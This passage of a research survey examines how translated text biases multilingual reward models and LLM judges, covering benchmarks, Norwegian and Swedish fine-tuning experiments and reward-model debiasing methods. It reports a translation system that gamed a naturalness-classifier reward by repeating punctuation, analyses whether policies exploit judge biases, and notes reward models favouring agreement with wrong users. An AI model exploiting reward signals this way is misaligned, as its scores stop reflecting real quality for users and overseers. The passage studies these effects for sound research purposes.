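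The benchmark can't show whether a reward model is biased for or against translated text, because both responses in a pair are translations and any artifact they share cancels out. A developer who used it to check a reward model trained on translated data could miss a severe bias.

Another part of M-RewardBench does compare translations of different quality. Human translators had scored several translations of the same text, and the reward models had to pick the better of two. GPT-4o was correct on 95% of English-to-German pairs when the difference in quality was large and 61% when it was small. Eurus RM 7B, a dedicated reward model, scored 91% and 61%. Reward models can recognise a clearly worse translation. But neither option is native text, so these results don't show how a reward model would score a good translation against a native answer.

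### What MM-Eval adds

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) argues against translating whole preference benchmarks, because translation errors can make the labels wrong and translationese can influence the scores. Its main benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages.

The part of MM-Eval closest to native text is a set of 444 chat pairs in seven languages, taken from conversations that people wrote and ranked. Twelve judges and reward models scored between 63% and 75% on these pairs. The Skywork reward model had the best overall score on MM-Eval, at 76.2%, but was near the bottom on the chat pairs, at 63.5%.

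Language models or translation systems produced the responses in MM-Eval's reasoning, safety and language-mixing parts, which make up 82% of the pairs, so Pombal and colleagues are generous in describing it as mostly native speakers' data. Native speakers did review the language-mixing part. The chat pairs can show whether a reward model works on text written by people, but not whether it would favour that text over a translation, because they don't compare the two.

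The safety part does contain such a comparison, though Son and colleagues did not design it as a test of translationese. GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen responses, which are refusals, directly in each language. The rejected responses are harmful English answers that the researchers translated with Google Translate. They found the refusals more fluent, but argue that this does no harm because the chosen response is then both safer and more fluent.

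That makes the labels reliable but the scores harder to interpret. A reward model that penalised translated text would be right more often even if it couldn't recognise danger. In practice, eight of the twelve models often chose the translated response and scored below 50%. FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, scored 14%.

A preference for answers that do what the user asked is a simpler explanation for this than a preference for translated text. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models readily learned to favour compliance and had to memorize the cases in which a refusal won. A developer could test between the two explanations by translating the refusals as well and checking whether the scores change.

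MM-Eval also has a set of identical tests in 122 languages, built from Belebele. Each pair contains a coherent reading-comprehension exercise and a scrambled one. Son and colleagues measure consistency with

LCI = (1/N) × Σ (ΔSᵢ / ΔS_max),

where N is the number of languages, ΔSᵢ is the average difference between the good and bad exercises' scores in language i, and ΔS_max is the largest such difference in any language. For instance, differences of 4, 3 and 2 points in three languages give an LCI of 0.75. The commercial judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models struggled to exceed 0.6.

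In languages with little data, judges gave good exercises lower scores than in other languages and bad ones higher scores. One judge gave the same good exercise 5 out of 5 in English and 1 in Malayalam, citing a fault that wasn't there. This supports the explanation given earlier that Zhang and colleagues' judges chose the worse text more often in these languages because they understood them less well, not because they favored machine translation.

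Finally, Son and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. Five reward models each picked the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems in several languages. MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in the results, and M-RewardBench scores explained almost none. With only five reward models, this result is at most suggestive. Mathematics also makes up 40% of MM-Eval, which may explain the close match better than the benchmark's limited use of translation does.

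### English pairs against translated pairs

If translation damages preference data, a reward model trained on the English originals might do better in other languages than one trained on the translations. Hong and colleagues found this when they trained two three-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on their 86,000 English pairs and separately on each translated version. With both base models, the English-trained reward models had higher average accuracy in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The gains ranged from 2.6 percentage points (Qwen in Spanish, from 75.5% to 78.1%) to 6.0 (Llama in Italian, from 73.0% to 79.0%).

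The advantage was not uniform. In Chinese, the reward model trained on translations did better in chat and worse in reasoning for Qwen, as it did for Llama.

Hong and colleagues argue that training reward models on other languages disrupts the base model more than training on English does. As evidence, they compared the reward models' internal representations of the same passages in five languages. The English-trained models stayed closest to the original language model. The Korean-trained models moved furthest from it, and their representations of the five versions became more alike.

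The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to translation, because the reward models trained on translated text were also trained on a different language. To separate the two effects, one could translate the English pairs into Korean and back, then train another English reward model on the result. If that model did as badly as the Korean one, translation would be the likely cause.

The benchmark was also a translation, so the reward models trained on translated text should have had an advantage in familiarity. They still lost.

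When Hong and colleagues trained policies on answers written directly in each language, rankings from the English-trained reward models gave better results in three languages and a tie in Chinese, according to a language-model judge.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result for summaries and open-ended dialogue. Reward models trained in one language worked in others, and both people and language models sometimes preferred the policy trained with a reward model from another language to the one trained with a same-language reward model. One possible reason is that a reward model can't learn a language's artifacts if it never trains on text in that language. It could still carry over a preference for length or formatting, which look much the same in any language.

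### Translated training data against model-written data

Pombal and colleagues also tested a judge trained only on English, which changes how to read their comparison of translated and Claude-written data. The added data was in French, Portuguese and Chinese. In the table, "best of 30" is a practical test in which the judge picked the best of 30 answers from a small model in French, Chinese and Hindi. The figure is the expected win rate of the chosen answers against the model's ordinary ones.

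| Judge's training data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.6% | 78.2% | 61.4% |
| With translated data | 62.8% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| With Claude-written data | 64.8% | 76.9% | 68.7% |

On MM-Eval, adding Claude-written data made almost no difference, while adding translated data lowered accuracy by nearly two points. The gap between the two judges therefore comes mostly from harm done by the translated data. Translated data still improved the best-of-30 result by five points over English alone, and Claude-written data improved it by seven.

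Some of the difference between the two datasets may also come from the writer, since GPT-4 wrote the English text behind the translated dataset and Claude wrote the other. A cleaner experiment would compare text Claude writes directly in the target language with a translation of the same material written by Claude in English.

The safety part of MM-Eval may also have affected the comparison. The translated answer there is always the wrong one, so a judge would score lower if training on translated responses had made it more tolerant of translated text. Comparing the two judges' scores on that part alone would be a simple check.

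### A direct test for translated text

Direct evidence that a reward model exploits an artifact requires an experiment that changes the artifact, keeps the quality of the response the same, and finds that the score changes. In English, the RM-Bench design and the hedging experiment come close to this, while the correlations with model style and the memorization results are indirect evidence. For translated text, all the evidence in this section is indirect, because none of these experiments compared the scores of a native answer and an equally good translation. The results show that translated training data can make a reward model or judge less accurate, but they don't show that a preference for or against translationese is the cause.

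A developer could run the missing test with four answers to each prompt. A native speaker writes one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. The developer translates both into English and back, using the same system that produced the training data. Native readers then confirm that the translations kept the original meaning and rate how natural each answer sounds.

Suppose the reward model gives these average scores:

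| | Native | Back-translated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Back-translation costs 0.8 points and a wrong answer costs 1.5, so the reward model still ranks the correct translation above the wrong native answer.

The readers' ratings then show whether the 0.8-point penalty is for an artifact or for phrasing that readers also find stiff.

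## What a model learns when trained on such data or rewards

A policy can acquire an artifact in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it copies the artifact from example responses, and can learn one it has never written before. In on-policy training, a reward model or judge may score the policy's own responses higher when they contain the artifact, which can only make the policy's existing habits more or less common.

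### Copying an artifact and being rewarded for it

Suppose 70% of the example responses open with a literal translation of an English phrase. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make the examples as probable as possible, so a model that learned them perfectly would open 70% of its own responses that way, whether it had started at 0% or 90%.

A reward changes the policy's starting rate instead of replacing it. With the KL penalty described earlier, the best possible policy is

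π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If responses with the artifact earn a bonus of b and are otherwise no better or worse, the odds of the artifact increase by a factor of e^(b/β).

If a policy produces the artifact in 20% of its responses, the odds of the artifact are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β at 0.5, the spurious bonus of 0.85 from the earlier worked example multiplies those odds by e^1.7, about 5.5, which gives odds of 1.37 and a rate of 58%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 4,900 and nearly every response contains the artifact.

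| Rate before training | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 33% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A penalty lowers the rate by the same mechanism. With β at 0.5, deducting 0.85 would cut the rate from 20% to about 4%.

Real training may stop well short of these figures, especially for rare artifacts. If training compares eight responses to each prompt, the bonus matters only when some contain the artifact and others don't. That happens for 83% of prompts when the policy produces the artifact 20% of the time, but for only 0.08% of prompts when it produces it once in 10,000 responses.

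DPO falls between the two routes. It trains on stored responses, so it can raise the probability of phrases the policy would almost never generate itself. Some versions also train the policy to reproduce the chosen response, as *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* does by adding a term to the DPO loss.

### Three Norwegian models

Samuel and colleagues compared the two routes directly. They started with NorMistral 11B, a version of the multilingual model Mistral Nemo trained further on Norwegian text. They trained it on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer prompts, then made two models from it.

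The on-policy model was given translated prompts from No Robots, an English dataset with human-written responses, and answered them in Norwegian. The judge, the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, graded each answer from 1 to 10, using the English response as a reference. The other model learned to reproduce Norwegian translations of the No Robots responses, made by Tower-Plus, a 72-billion-parameter translation model. The third model in the comparison was the judge.

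Each model answered the same 100 prompts, all written by native Norwegian speakers. This gave 300 pairs of answers, and five native speakers compared every pair for fluency alone, ignoring accuracy. Each annotator needed 15–20 hours. A model won a pair if more annotators preferred its answer, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| On-policy against translated fine-tuning | 67.5% |
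| On-policy against Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Translated fine-tuning against Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

In the first comparison, the on-policy model won roughly half of the pairs, lost about one in six, and tied on about a third. Both Norwegian-trained models wrote well, and most of the difference came from occasional translationese. For example, when asked to describe the Eurovision Song Contest, a version of the translated model trained for one extra pass through the data wrote *på en natt i mai*, a literal translation of "on one night in May", where Norwegian needs no preposition. This is a mistake as well as a trace of translation, so readers had good reason to reject it.

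The annotators' guidelines told them to look for translationese and gave examples, so ordinary users might notice less of it. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of on-policy training from the effect of avoiding translated text, since the on-policy model learned from its own responses and the other model from translated ones. Fine-tuning on responses by native writers would have separated these effects, but Norwegian has no such dataset.

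### A fluency scorer trained partly on back-translation

Human comparisons were too expensive to run for every variant, so Samuel and colleagues trained a scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models. Some training pairs matched sentences by learners of Norwegian with corrected versions. In the others, the preferred sentence was native Norwegian, and the rejected one was the same sentence after randomly chosen models from the OPUS collection had translated it into English and back.

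Where the annotators had agreed on a winner, the scorer picked the same answer 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual annotators matched the consensus (83.2%). The scorer also ranked the models in the same order as the annotators, giving the on-policy model 92.2%, the translated model 85.7% and Mistral Nemo 65.3%.

Samuel and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with other translation systems:

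| System that translated the responses | Parameters | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7% |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4% |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 75.5% |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4% |
| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2% |

A better translation system helps, but even with the best one, the model scored below the on-policy result. The results at the bottom of the table are less certain because the scorer had learned to reject text from OPUS systems and may have been unusually good at detecting their traces. It was also built on NorMistral, like the policies it scored, and could favour text familiar to that model.

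A small amount of translated text lowered the score. The policy scored 94.2% after on-policy training when the first stage used the 1,000 English conversations once, and 91.0% when it used the same conversations machine-translated into Norwegian. Going through the English conversations four times gave 92.8%, so longer training on English also reduced fluency somewhat. These differences are small, but the later on-policy training evidently did not erase the effect of the first stage.

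### Disfluent judges and fluent policies

If a reward passes on a judge's bad habits, a judge that writes poor Norwegian should produce a policy that does too. To test this, Samuel and colleagues trained a separate policy with each of eight judges:

| Judge | Reading comprehension | Judge's own fluency | Policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5% | 67.0% | 92.2% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0% | 83.4% | 94.2% |
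| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.9% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7% | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6% | 39.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7% | 43.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0% | 50.7% | 92.9% |

The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's fluency was 0.067, but with only eight judges, this is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The ranges are more convincing, since the judges' fluency varied by 45 points and the policies' by about two.

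This is evidence against the view that a policy inevitably exploits its judge's weaknesses. Samuel and colleagues attribute the result to the policy learning only from its own responses, which were fluent because of its earlier training on Norwegian. They also argue that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. The worked example suggests the same result, because a bonus for translationese has little effect on a policy that rarely produces it.

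Another possible explanation is that the judges did not favour literal Norwegian. The experiment measured how well they write, but not whether they prefer literal Norwegian to natural Norwegian. Their instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and conciseness, with no separate criterion for sounding native. The English reference answer could have pulled them towards literal wording, since Kunz and colleagues found that an English source has this effect on the probabilities that models assign to Swedish, but there is no sign of this in the policies' scores.

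The result covers only one language, closely related to English, and a policy that was already fluent. The scorer also rates responses one at a time, so it could miss traces that appear only across many answers. A harder test would start with a policy that often sounds translated and use judges with a known preference for translationese. If the policy's translationese increased with the strength of that preference, that would be direct evidence of exploitation.

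### Swedish idioms

Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, examined the copying route in more detail with two new sets of sentence pairs. One set pairs each of 479 Swedish idioms with a version in which one word is wrong. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears, so the wrong version has *apelsiner* ("oranges"), as in English. The other set pairs translationese with natural Swedish, taking examples from the book that Kunz and colleagues also used. For "I enjoy drawing", the literal version is *Jag njuter av att rita* and the natural one is *Jag tycker om att rita*.

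A model passes an item if the better sentence is more predictable to it, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy before and after instruction tuning on machine-translated conversations. The translationese results cover only equal-length pairs in which the natural version is clearly better. This left 98 pairs for the small models and 134 for the large one.

| Test | Small model, Swedish only | Small model, English then Swedish | Llama 3 8B, further trained on Scandinavian text |
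|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Swedish over translationese | 58% → 50% | 69% → 50% | 82% → 60% |
| Idioms | 63% → 49% | 82% → 68% | 94% → 89% |
| Correct word choice | 77% → 73% | 86% → 81% | 90% → 87% |
| Word order and missing words | 90% → 86% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 98% |

Tuning did little damage to the large model's grammar but removed most of its preference for natural Swedish. That preference had also taken the model longest to learn. Before any Scandinavian training, Llama 3 had already reached 95% of its eventual score on word order and missing words. It needed 3,900 training steps to reach the same point on idioms and 5,325 on translationese.

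The losses came early in tuning, so using less translated data may not prevent them. Kunz suggests a lower learning rate, or mixing natural Swedish text into the tuning data, but tested neither. Quality control may not prevent the losses either. Gemma, Google's open model, was instructed to write natural, idiomatic Swedish when translating the conversations used to tune the small models, and Kunz found little obvious translationese in a sample of 20.

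Translation may not account for the whole drop. The conversations consisted largely of structured, technical answers, and Kunz points out that a more formal style would also make idioms less likely. Tuning the same models on conversations written directly in Swedish would show how much of the drop translation causes. The test also measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, whereas the Norwegian annotators judged text the models wrote. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning on translated responses makes a model's language less natural.

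### Translated text from the start of training

Translated text can also affect a model during pretraining. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* tested this in English, where good native text is plentiful for comparison. It trained models with 125 million parameters on web pages that Gemma had translated into English from 24 languages, one model per language, and compared them with models of the same size trained on native English web pages.

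None of the models trained on a gigabyte of translated text matched the one trained on a gigabyte of native text. On native web text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3, and the best of the others, trained on translations from Swedish, had 21.0. The test pages came from the same collection as the native model's training data, which gave it an advantage, but it also did better on news, travel and textbook passages from elsewhere. On a test of English grammar, the native model scored between 75% and 76%, while the models trained on translations from Swedish and Javanese scored 74.4% and 69.0%.

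Models scored higher on grammar when the source language's sentence structure resembled that of English, with a correlation of 0.61. Translation quality made no clear difference to grammar scores, though it strongly predicted perplexity. A developer who switches to a better translation system might therefore get more fluent text overall without removing the grammatical traces of the source language.

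Each model also predicted translations slightly better when they came from languages similar to its own source language. This suggests that the models had learned traces of particular languages as well as features common to all translations. However, the web pages in each language covered different subjects, so the study could not fully separate the effects of subject and grammar. With a tenth of the training text, models trained on translations did not score consistently worse on grammar.

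Preference data is usually translated in the other direction, from English into a language that the translation system handles less well, so the effects there may be larger. If similarity between the two languages matters in the same way, translated data would distort a Korean or Tamil model's grammar more than a Swedish one's.

Translated text can still be useful for training. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of training text translated into 36 languages. In the five languages tested, models trained on it scored much higher on standard benchmarks than models trained on native text. But the benchmarks' multiple-choice questions did not reveal differences between translation systems that appeared when a judge compared the fluency of the models' free-form writing. A developer who measures only benchmark accuracy could conclude that the choice of translation system hardly matters.

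### Translating the prompts but not the responses

The Norwegian results suggest that when a language has a fluent base model, it is better to translate only the prompts and let the policy write the responses. Artifacts in the prompts then matter less, because the policy takes them as input but doesn't learn to reproduce them.

The responses still need scores, and translating them into English for an English reward model seems to work badly. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* compared four ways of scoring pairs of responses and checked each against GPT-4o's choices. Three of them used the reward implicit in an English DPO model. Averages over Spanish, Russian, German and French were:

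| What the reward model scored | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| English prompt and original response | 65% |
| Translated prompt and original response | 56% |
| English prompt and response translated into English | 47% |
| A separate reward model trained on multilingual chat data | 62% |

Translating the responses reduced agreement to about chance. The policy being trained translated them, so a stronger system might have preserved more of the difference between good and bad responses. The comparison also favours the first method, because the researchers used it to choose which responses to pair. Even so, the low agreement is a reason for caution about designs like Okapi's, in which ChatGPT ranked English translations of the responses.

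### Generating responses in the language

A model trained on another model's responses learns to copy that model's habits. How well a model understands a language is a poor guide to how well it writes in it. Among the Norwegian judges, Qwen 2.5 72B had the best reading comprehension but one of the lowest fluency scores, so it would be better at judging Norwegian answers than at writing them.

The language of the prompt can also affect how natural the responses are. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, asked six models for descriptions of Wikipedia topics. The Chinese descriptions were consistently more natural with Chinese instructions than with English ones. For French, the effect varied by model.

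Some languages have neither a fluent base model nor a model that could write good examples. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise for Wolof, a West African language with little digital text. After two native speakers assessed 50 translated sentences, the developers combined instructions translated by Google Translate with native and bilingual material. They regard translated data as imperfect supervision, not as a substitute for native text. The results from Swedish and Norwegian suggest that a model trained this way will pick up some translationese, but for a language like Wolof the alternative may be a model that can't follow instructions at all.

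### Keeping origin equal within pairs

If both responses in a pair have the same origin, the label can't depend on origin. *More is Less* (2025) examines English safety training where the origins differed, with GPT-4 writing the chosen responses and the model being trained writing the rejected ones. A linear classifier could easily tell the two groups apart, and the paper concludes that the model was learning surface differences in style instead of what makes a response safe.

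Training worked best when the classifier in the earlier test, which predicts labels from the responses alone, was moderately accurate. Near-perfect accuracy is therefore a warning sign. But if the two groups of responses are almost identical, the model has little to learn from. This pattern comes from comparing whole datasets, which may have differed in other ways.

When both responses in a pair are translations, the preference labels don't distinguish translated from untranslated text. The policy will still learn translated wording if the training includes a term for reproducing the chosen response. Sampling both responses from a fluent policy avoids this problem and the one caused by pairing responses of different origin.

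### Using unnatural text as the rejected response

The opposite approach deliberately makes a text's origin predict its label, by using native text as the chosen response and an unnatural version of it as the rejected one. Guo and colleagues tried this in Chinese.

They began by measuring how far models' writing differs from native writing across a whole collection of texts. For vocabulary, they compared how often each word occurs in the two collections:

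JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where P and Q are the word frequencies in the human and model texts, and M is their average. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical.

For grammar, they turned each sentence into a tree showing which words depend on which, and counted the structures that each pair of trees shared. The divergence is

average similarity among human sentences + average similarity among model sentences − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

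If these averages were 10, 12 and 9, the divergence would be 10 + 12 − 18, or 4.

The divergence between two sets of human texts serves as a baseline. For Chinese vocabulary, this baseline was 25.9, compared with 33.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 37.1 for Qwen2 7B. All six models exceeded the human baseline by more in Chinese than in English.

Some of the differences came from English grammar. In equal-sized samples of word sequences, a pattern typical of English passives ("he was named") appeared 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. Qwen's Chinese was less natural, which is surprising because Qwen comes from a Chinese company. Guo and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers used more model-written text in its initial training, but they could not check this.

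To improve two of the models, the researchers took essays and answers originally written in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English and back. They discarded pairs in which the original and the back-translation were nearly identical or too different, then used DPO to train the two models to prefer the originals. The table shows the results when each model had produced its own back-translations.

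| Model and task | Vocabulary divergence | Grammar divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, essays | 34.9 → 35.1 | 12.6 → 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1, answers | 28.1 → 28.0 | 12.2 → 9.4 |
| Qwen2, essays | 41.5 → 40.6 | 22.7 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2, answers | 28.1 → 26.9 | 12.3 → 11.2 |

The clearest gain was in the grammar of Llama's answers. Most of the other changes were small, and Llama's vocabulary in essays became slightly less natural, though Guo and colleagues call the improvements consistent. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test did not fall.

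Human annotators asked to check the measures found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts, so readers may miss much of what the training changed. A developer might still want a model that writes more like native speakers overall, but these labels don't show that users would prefer its answers.

The main risk is that the model learns to detect back-translation instead of learning to write naturally. Every rejected response has passed through the same translator, so any quirk of that translator predicts the label perfectly. Learning to avoid these quirks does not improve the policy's writing if the policy never produces them.

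*Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (Lai, Ploeger and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can exploit a detector it is trained against. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve an English-to-Dutch system for translating books. The rewards came from COMET, a measure of translation accuracy, and from classifiers trained to recognise more natural text. The system learned to repeat punctuation marks because this raised its reward, and the researchers had to remove the repeated marks from its output.

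Lai and colleagues trained a model with a single reward, a classifier that had learned to tell original Dutch from human translations. The share of output the classifier labeled as original rose only from 28.1% to 30.3%, while a measure of lexical diversity fell from 90.4 to 26.8. Adding COMET to the reward brought diversity back to 91.0.

Another classifier distinguished human translations from machine ones. The effect of combining it with COMET depended on whether the training also kept the system close to its original human translations:

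| Training | Judged human by the classifier | Type-token ratio | Estimated translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.9% | 0.150 | 2.66 |
| With both rewards, kept close to the human translations | 33.4% | 0.150 | 2.63 |
| With both rewards only | 52.2% | 0.121 | 3.06 |

Without that constraint, the system's output passed the classifier much more often, but its vocabulary was narrower and its translations were worse. This is direct evidence that training can exploit a translationese detector. However, it comes from a translation system, and the detector rewarded text that looked less machine-translated. The usual worry about preference data is the opposite, that a reward model will favour translationese.

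A developer who uses back-translated text as the rejected response can reduce the risk that the model learns a translation system's quirks by using several systems and adding other kinds of unnatural text, such as the learners' sentences in the Norwegian scorer's training data. The developer can also test for this problem by keeping one translation system out of training. If the model recognises unnatural text from the systems it trained on but not from the new one, it has learned the quirks of the training systems.

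## Correcting a biased reward model or judge

A developer who finds that a reward model scores translated text unfairly can retrain the model or adjust its scores. Retraining is the better choice when the labels are wrong, for example because translation damaged the code in some responses. Adjusting the scores cannot make up for what the model never had a chance to learn. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the developer has to change the preference pairs or their labels.

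Correcting a finished model takes much less data and computing power than retraining it. A developer can also correct a reward model that someone else trained, and can weaken or undo the correction. But most methods need access to the model's internal states, which rules out judges that companies offer only as a service. Each correction also removes only the biases the developer has identified.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

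Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues correct this list in four steps:

1. Collect responses with and without the unwanted feature, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
2. Average h over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p.
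3. For each new response, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part: h′ = h − α(p·h)p.
4. Compute the score from h′ instead of h.

With α at 1, the subtraction removes the entire component along p, and a smaller α removes only part of it. To remove several biases at once, the developer first adjusts the bias directions to be at right angles to each other.

The last step in many reward models is a weighted sum, r = w·h, so the correction lowers each score by α(p·h)(w·p). Suppose p represents length, w·p is 0.4, and p·h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. Length then adds 1.2 points to the long answer's score and 0.4 to the short one's. Removing the direction completely (α = 1) subtracts both amounts, so the long answer loses the 0.8-point advantage it got from length.

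The subtraction also removes any information about quality that lies along p. For translationese, the two groups should therefore be native answers and back-translations that native readers rate as equally good. If the back-translations were worse, p would partly represent quality, and the four-answer test described earlier would reveal this. A successful correction closes the 0.8-point gap between native and back-translated answers but keeps the 1.5-point gap between correct and wrong ones.

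### Length bias and its overcorrection

Fein and colleagues tested the method on English text, starting with length. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt a set of school mathematics problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct and one wrong solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model also expanded the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one has been expanded.

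None of the five reward models consistently preferred correct solutions regardless of length. The old DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct one when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

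Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases. It also worked on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark that was not used to find the direction, where the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers counted any loss clearly below five percentage points as acceptable, which is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

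For the Skywork model built on Llama, the correlation between length and reward rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. This is the intended direction, because the model had penalised long solutions in mathematics. The result also shows why this correlation is a poor measure of bias. Longer responses may often be better on a general benchmark, so a reward model can score them higher overall and still undervalue a long correct solution.

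In the test closest to real use, the reward models chose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. On general prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The chosen responses also did better for four of the five models in a comparison that controls for length. In mathematics, the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For the general prompts, Fein and colleagues calculated a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Developers should probably calculate a new direction for each type of task and each language.

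Cruder corrections can reverse a bias completely. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested two existing length corrections on FsfairX using RM-Bench. The correct answer has the more attractive style in the benchmark's easy setting, but not in its hard one.

| Correction to FsfairX | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
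| None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Subtracting a fitted effect of length | 59.6% | 80.1% |

A reward model unaffected by style would score the same in both settings. The fixed penalty moved FsfairX closer to this, but the fitted correction overshot, and the model then did much better when the correct answer was the plain one. A developer who checked only the hard setting would have chosen the fitted correction and missed the overshoot.

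### Biases that a single direction doesn't capture

The right strength of a correction varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and its accuracy. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but at 1.5 times that strength it fell to 0.01. For the Skywork model built on Llama, full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the correction removed useful information that the preferred confidence level had carried about whether an answer was right.

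The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored the agreeing response higher in 24–63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to a particular model's style in the same resistant group as agreement. They support this with a removal experiment for agreement, but for style they rely mainly on the argument that style is mixed up with content and its effect depends on the prompt. They therefore expect that removing any single direction would not eliminate this sensitivity.

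Translationese could belong to either group, so developers have to test it for each language pair. A few overused words might well share a direction. But translation also affects word order, omits words and produces unusual frequencies of function words, and some of these are faults that a reward model should detect.

### DIBJudge: a separate channel for the artifact

Zhang and colleagues used retraining to build DIBJudge, a judge designed to ignore translationese. DIB stands for "disentangled information bottleneck". During training, DIBJudge passes the text X through two channels. One produces a representation Z_r, which the judge uses to reach its verdict Y. The other produces Z_b, which is meant to absorb the artifact S and which the judge doesn't use to reach Y.

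The training objective uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero when the two are independent. Training minimises

−I(Y; Z_r) + β I(X; Z_r) − γ I(S; Z_b) + λ I(Z_r; Z_b),

where β, γ and λ set the importance of the last three terms. (This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) The terms do the following:

- **Prediction**, −I(Y; Z_r), keeps whatever the first channel needs to reach the right verdict.
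- **Compression**, β I(X; Z_r), discards other details of the text from that channel.
- **Bias capture**, −γ I(S; Z_b), makes the second channel carry as much information about the artifact as possible.
- **Disentanglement**, λ I(Z_r; Z_b), discourages the two channels from carrying the same information.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large model, so Zhang and colleagues use substitutes. For bias capture, they train the second channel on two tasks based on their proposed causes of the bias: matching texts with their back-translated versions, and predicting the probability a language model assigns to a text. For disentanglement, they penalise the covariance between the two channels. This removes linear relationships, but the first channel could still carry the artifact through nonlinear ones.

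In the main comparison, bias severity was 0.247 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.083 with DIBJudge, so the share of consistent verdicts in favour of the human text rose from about 75% to 92%. DIBJudge also reduced two biases that its training had not targeted. The correlation between a response's length and its rating fell from 0.553 to 0.314, and bias severity for the judge's own writing fell from 0.314 to 0.219.

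Accuracy on the standard benchmarks also rose. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter DIBJudge with the Qwen3 model it was trained from and with mR3, a judge that other researchers trained from the same model on the same data.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.1% | 88.8% | 82.2% |
| mR3 | 88.6% | 90.1% | 85.3% |
| DIBJudge | 91.4% | 91.0% | 87.5% |

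These gains provide little evidence about translationese, since M-RewardBench, as explained earlier, can't detect a preference for translated text over native text. DIBJudge also has an extra encoder, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which may have helped. The results do show that the method doesn't have to make a judge less accurate.

The fall in bias severity is harder to interpret. A score of about 0.5 means no preference, so both judges favoured the human text. If the two texts in each pair were equally good, DIBJudge's score of 0.083 would mean a strong bias against translation, further from neutral than the ordinary judge's score.

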